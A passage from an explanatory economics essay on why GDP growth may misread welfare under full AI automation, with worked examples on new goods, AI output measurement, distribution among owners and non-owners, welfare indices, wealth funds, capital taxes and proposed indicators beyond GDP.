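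As in Trammell's formula for machine-made goods and human services, people tire of what is plentiful, so concerts take a growing share of spending. When they reach half, GDP grows by 3 per cent:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%

Eventually concerts take nearly all spending, and growth falls almost to 1 per cent. Everyone has as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, plot the histories with and without music side by side. People are better off in the one with music, but its real GDP falls further and further behind.

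Suppose the average growth rate is 3 per cent during the first 20 years of concerts. GDP then grows 1.8-fold, whereas it would have grown 2.7-fold with food alone. If everyone then forgot how to play the violin, concerts would disappear and GDP would fall. The country would produce only food, and exactly as much of it as a country that had never had concerts, but its real GDP would be at least 32 per cent lower.

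Real GDP therefore depends on the order in which things happen. Suppose concerts take 20 per cent of spending while food is scarce and 60 per cent once food is plentiful. A 10 per cent rise in the number of concerts adds 2 per cent to GDP if it comes before the growth in food, and 6 per cent if it comes after. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) gives a calculated example of three countries that start and finish in identical positions, but whose growth rates would range from 2 to 3.5 per cent under the methods that national agencies use.

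These problems would disappear if everyone had the same tastes and those tastes did not change with income. If everyone, rich or poor, spent 60 per cent of their budget on food and 40 per cent on clothes, the weights would never move, and real GDP would rise and fall with a simple formula:

real GDP = food^0.6 × clothes^0.4

The result depends only on the amounts of food and clothing, not on the order in which they arrived. Everyone would also prefer a combination with a higher number, so more real GDP would always be better. Economists call tastes of this kind homothetic, and most growth models assume them. Actual tastes are different. As Trammell points out, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does.

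### Full automation with a new good

Trammell's 2025 post applies the same idea to automation. In its model, people's wellbeing is the logarithm of the quantity of an old good, plus the quantity (not logged) of a new one. Each doubling of the old good therefore halves the wellbeing that one more unit of it adds, while one more unit of the new good always adds the same amount.

| Period | Growth in ability to make the old good | Growth in ability to make the new good | GDP growth |
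|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2% | not yet invented | 2% |
| First 14 years of full automation | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Afterwards | 100% | 0% | 1.5% |

During those 14 years people put all the extra capacity into the new good, until they consume 66 units of it for every unit of the old one. The old good's share of spending is then 1/67. When the ability to make the old good starts doubling every year, GDP grows by 100 ÷ 67, or about 1.5 per cent. The old good's share never recovers, because its price halves each time its quantity doubles. Without the new good, GDP would have grown by 2 per cent, then 30 per cent, then 100 per cent, and people would have been worse off.

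This resembles the cost disease that the economist William Baumol described, in which slow-growing services such as live music hold back an economy whose factories keep improving. Trammell argues that the same thing could happen after machines had taken over every existing task, because people would invent new things to want. Riedel replied that this is still Baumol's effect. In his version both goods exist from the start, and GDP slows when people have enough of the first good to begin buying the second, whether or not machines have taken over production. He sees no reason for AI to cause more such turning points than earlier technology did. He would expect rapid growth if some people always wanted to build bigger computers or explore other galaxies. Trammell and Riedel therefore disagree mainly about what people would want, as Trammell and Imas do about human-intrinsic goods.

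### Good after good becomes free

In the most extreme model in Trammell's essay, growth never changes although technology keeps making extraordinary advances. The model has an endless line of goods, and one more unit of its length becomes free each year. Before a good becomes free, its price equals the number of years left, so one that will be free in six months costs 0.5. No good can provide more than 1 unit of wellbeing, however much of it people have. Everyone takes all they want of the free goods and spends a fixed budget of 0.25 on goods that will become free within a year.

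| Years until the good is free (also its price) | Quantity each person buys | Spending on it | Yearly growth in quantity | Spending × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 289% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 434% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.046 | 2,171% | 1 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.0069 | 14,476% | 1 |

As a good becomes nearly free, its quantity grows explosively, but spending on it shrinks at the same rate. Every good that people pay for therefore contributes equally to GDP growth, and the average stays at 1 ÷ 0.25, or 400 per cent a year, for ever.

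Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like, so the supply of old stories has already grown enormously, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He guesses that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. No one could tell from the 400 per cent figure alone how many goods had become free.

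### How much more AI did 2025 produce?

The growth formula uses quantities, but statisticians mostly collect figures in dollars. They get quantities by dividing spending by a price index. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's and does twice as much, they should record that the price has halved. They can estimate such changes by using sales data to work out how much buyers pay for each feature. According to the Conversable Economist blog, the official American price index for computers fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018, although buyers did not necessarily pay three quarters less for a computer.

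AI is improving far faster than computers did. The Bank of Canada staff paper *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates how much AI the United States produces.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37bn | $90bn | $219bn |
| Growth in spending | – | 145% | 142% |
| Growth in computing capacity | – | 212% | 214% |
| Growth in output, adjusted for quality | – | 2,290% | 2,271% |

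For AI that customers use, the adjustment starts with the price of text from a model with a fixed score on standard tests. That price falls by about 97 per cent a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as much text as a year earlier. But newer models write answers that are about 2.2 times longer each year, so a dollar buys only about 16 times as many answers. Spending also rises 2.4-fold, so output grows about 39-fold. For training new models, Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two thirds each year. The total in the table combines customer use and training, assuming that each uses about half of the computing power.

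The level of output measured in old prices is even less meaningful than the growth rate. They estimate that AI added about $251bn to the American economy in 2025. At 2023 prices, the same output would be worth $31.2 trillion, roughly as much as the entire economy produced. BEA warns that such figures overstate the importance of goods whose prices are falling sharply, and Riedel's transistors are a more extreme case.

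If all these improvements passed into final goods, they would have raised American real GDP growth by about 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound. Businesses buy much of the output as an intermediate good, which GDP leaves out. A law firm that uses a much better model to draft the same contracts for the same fees adds nothing to real GDP unless it saves on other purchases or frees staff to do something else. Test scores are also an uncertain guide to economic value. The Conversable Economist adds that once a tool is good enough for a job, extra power may be worth little to its user.

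Similar doubts arose about whether GDP captured the internet's benefits. Korinek and McKelvey cite studies that found statisticians had missed some of these benefits, but not enough to explain the slowdown in productivity growth. They think AI could be different because it can replace workers, whereas the number of people who could use earlier digital tools limited their value. The price of AI might stop falling once customers compare it with wages instead of the price of last year's model. Rising AI output would then show up in GDP quite suddenly.

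### Servants, lawyers and land

Turner (2018) argues in *Capitalism in the age of robots* that faster automation can lower measured productivity growth, because automated industries shrink as a share of the economy and people move into work that machines cannot improve.

He imagines 100 farmers who produce 100 units of food. Their productivity doubles, so 50 of them can grow the same amount. If the other 50 went to work in equally productive factories, total output would double. But the remaining farmers might prefer to hire them as servants. In the table, a servant's work is worth half a unit of food and farm productivity keeps doubling.

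| Doublings of farm productivity | Farmers | Servants | Total output | Growth since the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 125 | 25% |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 137.5 | 10% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 143.75 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 6.25 | 93.75 | 146.9 | 2.2% |

Under full automation, robots could be the servants too, so this limit would disappear. Turner's argument would then depend on two kinds of spending that could survive any amount of automation: contests and things nobody can make more of.

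In another version of the story, 25 of the surplus farmers become criminals and 25 become police officers. GDP leaves out theft but includes the cost of the police, so it rises although nobody has more to eat. Turner thinks much well-paid work, including lawsuits, advertising, tax planning and a good deal of finance, is partly a contest like this. Suppose such contests grow from 20 to 30 per cent of economic activity over 25 years, and half of them count towards GDP. If productivity in every activity improves by 2 per cent a year, GDP per worker grows by 1.77 per cent a year, but the output of things that improve people's lives grows by only 1.46 per cent.

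Whether GDP counts spending on a contest depends partly on arbitrary accounting conventions. A couple's divorce lawyers provide a final service, so their fees are in GDP, while a company's lawyers provide an intermediate service, which is not counted separately. Automation could therefore push measured growth either way. If both sides in every divorce used twice as much AI research, statisticians could record more legal services even though neither side had gained an advantage.

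Unlike lawsuits, land in the best places, famous brands and star footballers are in limited supply. Turner expects them to take a growing share of income as other goods become cheap. If people spent 80 per cent of their money on such things, whose quantity never changed, and the rest on goods made by robots, a 50 per cent rise in the robots' output would raise GDP by only 10 per cent.

Patent rules also affect GDP. Turner imagines drugs that let everyone live to 100 without disease. Suppose a million people take them. If a company charges $1,000 each under patent, the drugs add $1bn to GDP, and real GDP still counts them at that value after the patent ends if statisticians record the fall in price properly. If a government pays for the research and sells the drugs from the start at their manufacturing cost of $10, they add only $10m, though people's health is the same in both cases.

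### In defence of GDP growth

None of this shows that GDP is useless today. A 2026 Cato Institute article calls it one of economists' most reliable indicators of wellbeing, and Trammell accepts much of the evidence for that view. People generally live better in countries with higher GDP per person. Within a country, years of higher GDP are usually better than recession years, and richer centuries are better than poorer ones.

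Trammell argues that the usual links between GDP and living standards offer little help in comparing possible futures. Suppose a country's researchers can improve one product by 5 per cent a year, two products by 2.5 per cent each, or three by 1.7 per cent each. Each additional product makes people better off but slows growth. In this example, the country with the higher GDP at any moment could still afford more of every product, recessions would still hurt, and people would be better off after a century in which both GDP and the range of products had grown. Yet of all the futures open to that country, the best would have the slowest growth. Trammell therefore thinks that if people could learn future growth figures in advance, they should often hope for the lower one.

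He still expects growth to rise a great deal if machines can do everything, because they could do in ten years what would otherwise take people a thousand. His central guess for the peak growth rate comes from the reproduction of octopuses and is six or seven orders of magnitude above today's, meaning one to ten million times as fast. He gives a 1 in 4 chance that new goods, or other changes in what people want, would keep the peak below ten times today's rate. With his 1 in 3 chance that a scarce good holds growth below that level first, the overall chance is about even:

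1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2

He makes clear that these are personal judgements. He adds that a government could remove some of the limits by banning the scarce goods. A ban on hiring human performers or renting natural beaches would make GDP growth explode again but leave people worse off.

Trammell would use different measures for different questions. He suggests energy consumption for tracking how fast civilisation is using up the resources within its reach. He tentatively accepts real GDP growth as a guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, since people may pay attention to things roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.

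For living standards he prefers a measure that he developed with the economist Charles Jones. It uses the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, scaled up to one whole life. If people will give up $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the value is $13.7m, the figure that the US Department of Transportation uses. People pay more for safety when their lives get better, but also when an extra dollar matters less to them. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to separate the two:

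growth in lifetime wellbeing = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate at which people discount the future − interest rate

In Trammell and Jones's slides, the American figures for 1940 to 2024 are 6.0, 1 and 4.7 per cent, which gives a rise of 2.3 per cent a year, or nearly sevenfold overall. Their conventional calculation from consumption gives about a doubling. The first measure covers new goods, health and even freedom without anyone putting a price on each one, but it is fragile. Their baseline estimate for 1980 to 2024 is a fall of 0.5 per cent a year, and they note that if the right interest rate were 4 points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime wellbeing would have more than halved since 1940.

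The measure would also be hard to apply if wages disappeared, because economists estimate the value of a statistical life largely from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Without paid work, economists would have to rely on other choices, such as what people pay for safer cars. But a person with no income could pay nothing for safety, even if she valued her life highly.

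## What does GDP leave out about who gets the output and whether needs are met?

A growth rate gives little weight to people with little to spend. GDP doesn't measure who receives the output, so one economy can feed everyone while another with the same machines and the same GDP feeds almost no one. The two-owner economy shows this if its output is divided differently.

### Three worlds with the same machines

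In each version, A and B still own $1,000m of machines and consume $40m of household goods between them.

In the no-sharing world, A and B keep everything. In the payments world, each of the 998 receives $20,000 a year, or about $20m in total, which A and B would otherwise have spent on new machines. In the home-robot world, the 998 live in two-person households, and each household owns a robot that cooks, cleans and nurses. A robot costs $20,000 and lasts ten years, so A and B give the households about $1m of replacement robots a year, plus $4,000 of groceries and other supplies for each person. Similar services from restaurants, cleaning firms and nursing homes would cost $40,000 a person.

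| | No sharing | Payments | Home robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household goods for A and B | $40m | $40m | $40m |
| Household goods for the other 998 | $0 | $20m | $5m |
| New factory machines | $160m | $140m | $155m |
| GDP | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| GDP growth | 5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Home robots' work, at market prices | $0 | $0 | $40m |

Statisticians count a home robot in GDP once, when it is new, but its work falls outside the production boundary. If A owned the same robots and sold their services to a government that provided them free to the 998, GDP would be $240m, but nobody would eat better or get more care.

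GDP is the same in all three worlds, but it grows fastest in the no-sharing world and slowest in the payments world. If the shares stayed the same for 50 years, GDP would grow to 11.5 times its original size with no sharing and 4.4 times with payments.

That extra growth could matter to the 998 if the owners later decided to share. If A and B started handing over a tenth of GDP in year 50 of the no-sharing world, each of the 998 would get about $229,000 a year, compared with $88,000 by then in the payments world. But they would need to eat during those 50 years. How much the payments slow growth also depends on how they are set. If they stayed at $20,000 instead of rising with GDP, growth would recover to 4.7 per cent by year 50, and GDP would be 7.3 times its original size.

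### Median, adjusted and distributed income

The worlds rank differently on other measures. In the table, gifts of goods count as income, and, like GDP, every row except the last makes no deduction for worn-out machines.

| Measure | No sharing | Payments | Home robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median income after transfers | $0 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Average income × (1 − Gini) | $400 | $20,360 | $5,390 |
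| The same, counting the home robots' work | $400 | $20,360 | $45,390 |
| Share of net income going to the 998 | 0% | 22% | 6% |

Median income is the income of the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by income. Before transfers, it is zero in all three worlds, so it differs between them only if statisticians count the payments and gifts. It also doesn't show how people below the middle are doing. If 501 of the 998 received $20,000 and the other 497 received nothing, the median would still be $20,000.

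Some countries set their poverty line at a fraction of median income. In the no-sharing world, median income is zero, so the poverty line is too. Nobody can have an income below zero, so those countries' official figures would show no poverty.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all the income. Multiplying average income by 1 minus the Gini therefore lowers the average more where inequality is higher. In the no-sharing world the average is $200,000 and the Gini is 0.998, which gives $400.

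The result is the same as repeatedly picking two people at random, noting the lower of their incomes and averaging the results. In the no-sharing world, the lower income is above zero only if both picks are owners, which happens 4 times in a million. Each owner's income is $100m, so the average is $400. The measure would also be $400 if everyone had an income of $400, but nobody in this world has an income near that. It would also grow by 5 per cent a year, to about $4,600 after 50 years, while the 998 non-owners still received nothing.

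The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP considered a headline figure of this kind in *Counting What Counts* (2026). The figure would be household disposable income per person, raised for countries that are more equal than a fixed reference level and lowered for the rest. The group noted that the data already exist for many countries, but its members couldn't agree on any headline figure. Household income also leaves out profit that companies keep. If A and B reinvested through their companies and paid themselves only the $40m they consume, average household income would be $40,000, and the simple Gini adjustment would reduce it to $80.

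The adjustment is more informative for an economy with many owners. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. Average income would then have to rise to 2.3 times its current level to keep the adjusted figure unchanged.

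Trammell and Patel expect the Gini to rise further. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house gains little from automation. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. If dividends on those shares were everyone's only income, the average person in the poorest half would receive a fifth of today's average income, even after a tenfold rise in the average. Trammell and Patel use 0.95 as an example of where the Gini might settle. At that level, average income would have to grow nearly 12-fold to keep the adjusted figure steady. The highest national Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

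Distributional national accounts take official national income, after depreciation, and assign every dollar to a person, including profit that companies keep. Economists can then publish a growth rate for each group, and the groups' incomes add up to the national total. In the no-sharing world, the owners' income grows by 5 per cent and the other 998 people have none. In the year payments begin, the owners' net income drops from $90m to $70m, the 998 receive $20m, and the national total does not change. Of the measures in the table, this one gives the fullest picture of who receives the output.

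The accounts still depend on judgements about how to assign spending that benefits everyone. Suppose a government spent $20m on robot police to guard the machines. If statisticians assigned that spending equally to everyone, each of the 998 would appear to receive about $20,000 a year, though they could not spend any of it on food. The accounts also record income in money, which doesn't show whether needs are met. An income of $20,000 is plenty if food costs $1,000 a year, but not if it costs $25,000.

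### Choosing a country by lottery

In *Beyond GDP?* (2010), the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow build a welfare index. They imagine someone who will live a whole life as a random person in some country, without knowing in advance whether that person will be rich or poor, or will die young. The index is the fraction of American consumption that would make living as a random American just as attractive.

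In the simplest version, four differences from the United States add up:

log of welfare = life expectancy + average consumption + free time − inequality

Jones and Klenow use the logarithm of consumption, so doubling consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Their life expectancy term multiplies the percentage gap in years lived by how good a year of life is in the country.

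France had 67 per cent of American GDP per person in 2005 and 60 per cent of American consumption per person. But French people lived about three years longer than Americans, worked 535 hours a year per person compared with 877, and shared consumption more equally. Each of these differences added roughly 10 percentage points, bringing French welfare to 92 per cent of the American level.

Across countries, the index and GDP per person have a correlation of 0.98, which is one of the better arguments for using GDP as a guide. But the typical gap between the two was about 35 per cent in the 13 countries with detailed survey data. The correlation is also weak evidence about an economy without wages, because it comes from economies where most households live on wages, so average and typical consumption have tended to rise together.

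Using the consumption and inequality terms, the payments world in the two-owner economy is worth the same to the imaginary person as a guaranteed $20,280 a year. The no-sharing world is worth nothing, however much the owners consume, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If each of the 998 got $500 a year from a garden, the no-sharing world would be worth $511 a year, and doubling the owners' consumption would add 71 cents.

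The index handles home robots badly. According to Jones and Klenow's appendix (2016), the survey data leave out durable goods, so the index would count groceries but not robots. The robots would not raise measured leisure either, because the index treats every waking hour without paid work as leisure, including housework and care. Someone who nurses a parent all day is counted as having as much leisure as someone whose robot does it, and all 998 have the maximum in every world. The robots would affect the index only if better nursing helped people live longer.

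Jones and Klenow also acknowledge that some of their settings imply that a year of life has negative value for some people in the poorest countries. In a country where most people were that badly off, the life expectancy term would change sign, and earlier deaths would raise the score. Reversing the question avoids this because it values lost years at American living standards. They report the original version because it gives more cautious results.

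The index also measures welfare at a single point in time. Jones and Klenow assume that consumption grows at the same rate everywhere, so the index would miss the no-sharing world's faster growth. They warn that it describes countries in transition poorly, which is a serious limitation for an economy moving toward full automation.

### Goods that nobody pays for

Another measure, GDP-B, adds the benefits of free and new goods that GDP misses. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) estimate those benefits with experiments in which people choose between keeping a good and accepting money to go without it, and some participants' choices are carried out. They find that Facebook added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth. Better smartphones added about 0.63 points.

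Researchers could do the same for home robots by asking people how much money they would want to go a year without one. If the answer averaged $40,000 a person, the method would add about $40m to the home-robot world's $200m. Researchers would have to specify whether people were giving up one robot or all their robots. According to *How Should We Measure the Digital Economy?* (2019), people want more to give up a whole category of digital goods than the combined amount they want for giving up each app in it. Similarly, someone with two robots might accept a small sum to give up either one but want far more to give up both.

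GDP-B would still be a single total, and it would give more weight to the rich. Someone living on $5,000 a year might give up a robot for $10,000, while A might refuse $1m for an identical one. The method also assigns a high value to whatever people find hard to give up, so an AI companion designed to make its users dependent would add a great deal to GDP-B, even if they wished they had never started using it.

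### Income without wages

People already receive income that doesn't depend on current work, such as pensions, rent and dividends. Barnett and colleagues compare the end of wages to the end of child labour. Farm families once needed their children's work, but as machines made them richer, they could afford to send the children to school. Over the past century, rich countries' public social spending rose from less than 10 per cent of GDP to between 15 and 35 per cent. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to extend that trend. They calculate that if GDP and tax revenue both rose tenfold, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

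Barnett and colleagues' main example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce. Most state benefits go only to citizens, who can retire at 50 on pensions worth at least $5,700 a month. Barnett and colleagues think machines could support humanity as migrants support Qatari citizens. The comparison shows that a whole population can live well even if most of its members produce little of the output. But Qatari citizens are few, and they belong to the group that controls the state. Migrants live under the same government and add to the same GDP, but they receive few of the benefits. The 998 could end up in either position, depending on whether they had a legal claim on the output.

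Alaska's yearly dividend is an example of such a claim. Since the 1970s the state has put part of its oil revenue into an investment fund, which pays nearly every resident an equal amount each year, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The payments have lasted for more than four decades, and recipients don't have to work or be poor to get them. But the dividend is usually no more than a tenth of the $20,000 in the payments world, and almost everyone in Alaska needs another income. It has also proved less secure than it once looked. Since 2016 politicians have set it in the annual budget, usually below what the old formula would have paid.

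A similar fund could support the payments world without any yearly tax on A and B. The machines earn 9 per cent a year after wear. If the fund paid out 6 of those points and reinvested 3, it would grow as fast as the economy. To pay $20m a year, it would need to own $333m of machines, a third of the total. Acquiring them would be difficult, because either A and B would have to give up a third of their property or the government would have to buy shares before automation made them so valuable.

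Imas likes this approach because it might not discourage investment the way a tax on AI companies could. He compares his fund, whose shares nobody could sell, to plans for a privatised Social Security, in which workers own shares instead of relying on the next generation's wages. The ban on selling would matter more than it does for savings today, because someone with a job who wastes an inheritance can start saving again, but one of the 998 who sold a $334,000 stake and spent the money would have no way to earn it back. Trammell and Patel make the same point and suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend what they own.

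National funds would not help people in countries that own few machines. Trammell and Patel argue that poor countries have been able to catch up by importing equipment for their underused workers, but could no longer do so once machines could replace those workers. Countries' relative incomes would then depend mainly on how much capital they started with. Barnett and colleagues limit their reassurance to people in rich democracies, and acknowledge that others with no capital might starve.

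### Taxing the machines

Trammell and Patel favour a global capital tax that would take a larger share of bigger fortunes. Capital is easy to move, and full automation would make it easier, because factories would no longer need to be near skilled workers. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries. One raises its tax, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one in about ten years. If it earns 100 per cent, that takes a year. A country that kept its taxes low might also soon become too large for the others to punish.

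Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, but argue that it would be worth it because no other policy would keep both income and power widely shared. If A and B kept consuming $40m, an annual tax of 2 per cent on the value of their machines would raise $20m and produce the payments world, with growth of 3 per cent instead of 5. Trammell and Patel note that income from land and natural resources could fund some transfers without slowing growth, but it is at most about 5 per cent of all income. In the two-owner economy, that would be $10,000 a year for each of the 998.

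Brian Albrecht replies in Economic Forces that a tax on capital would hurt workers for as long as wages mattered. If a tax lowers the return on saving, people save less, the economy ends up with fewer machines, and workers become less productive. He adds that global coordination wouldn't solve this, because savers can avoid the tax by spending their money, without moving it abroad.

His argument can be tested with the formula used earlier, in which workers receive 60 per cent of income and capital 40. A $100,000 machine that loses a tenth of its value each year must earn $15,000 a year to give savers the 5 per cent they require. If a tax takes half of the return after wear, the machine must earn $20,000, and firms keep only those that can. The capital stock eventually falls by 38 per cent and wages by 17 per cent. The tax raises about 8 per cent of the original GDP, but even if workers received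 all of it, they would be nearly 4 per cent worse off than before.

Under full automation this harm disappears, because there are no wages to cut. The tax would slow growth instead, and the 998 would each gain $20,000 a year that they could not otherwise earn. But if the savers, A and B, refused to hold machines that earned less than 5 per cent after tax, a government could take at most 4 per cent of the machines' value without shrinking the economy, or about $40,000 for each of the 998. Albrecht and his opponents are partly describing different periods, since he is concerned with the decades before labour's share vanishes, if it ever does.

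Trammell and Patel later added a note about a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, which would not discourage saving. Suppose the tax took half of the $40m that A and B spend on themselves. The 998 would receive $20,000 each, investment would stay at $160m, and the economy would still grow by 5 per cent. But an owner who consumed nothing would pay no tax and would end up with nearly all the machines, as A did in the earlier example, so the tax would raise a shrinking share of GDP.

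People disagree about whether that concentration matters. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi says he would happily accept a long life with a thousand times his present wealth while somebody else owned galaxies. He thinks even a tiny tax could keep everyone in comfort. After 50 years of 5 per cent growth in the two-owner economy, giving $20,000 to each of the 998 would take less than 1 per cent of GDP. But he also warns that people with no capital would die without transfers, and that great fortunes can buy political power.

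### Companions for GDP, or a new account?

The UN expert group thinks that GDP measures economic activity well but that its designers never meant it to measure progress. It says judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "would be myopic", and proposes that governments publish 31 indicators alongside GDP. Nearly half come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which means many countries already collect them.

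Several of these would distinguish the three worlds. A poverty line fixed in a base year would put nearly all 998 people below it in the no-sharing world. The share of time spent on unpaid housework and care would fall sharply in the home-robot world, making it one of the few indicators to reflect the robots' work. Healthy life expectancy would show whether people were being fed and nursed. Other indicators, such as unused labour, young people without jobs or training, and women's hourly earnings compared with men's, would lose their meaning because they only make sense where people work for a living.

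The group admits that a set of indicators cannot show whether a country is better off overall when some improve and others worsen. Governments remain divided on whether to add a headline number. The United Nations (2026) reported on 10 November that talks aimed at a General Assembly resolution were resuming. Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data, and Britain tracks 59 measures of well-being.

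Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, thinks extra indicators are not enough. Besides the loss of wages, she raises a problem with prices, which give a rough idea of what people value. If AI can shape what people want, their purchases become a poor guide to what is good for them. Ruan therefore defines value as a lasting improvement in people's ability to live well, and treats output only as a means to that.

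She would keep GDP as one of five layers of national accounts. A second layer would cover people's health, finances, relationships and freedom to make their own choices. Another would cover how these differ between groups and whether anyone has fallen below a basic minimum. The other two would cover whether AI's gains have improved lives, and risks to future generations. Gains above the minimum could not make up for harm below it. The no-sharing world would fail under this rule even if its economy grew by 100 per cent a year.

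This proposal is much further from practical use than the UN group's. Ruan leaves the formula and estimates to later work, and it's hard to see how statisticians would measure some of the items, such as a society's "collective expansion of consciousness". She acknowledges that officials might manipulate the indicators, and that governments or companies might influence where the minimum is set. Both proposals keep GDP and differ mainly in how much authority they give the other measures. The UN group uses them to give a broader picture, while Ruan uses them to decide whether growth counts as progress at all.

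Ruan's accounts would also record whether people own a share of the capital, which the UN indicators largely miss. The 998 could each receive $20,000 a year as a gift that A and B can stop at any time, or as a dividend from a fund they own. This year's incomes, poverty rate and health would be the same either way. Ruan wants governments to count "widely distributed claims on AI-enabled capital" as a national asset. Each of the 998 would have about $334,000 of this asset with the fund and none with the gift.
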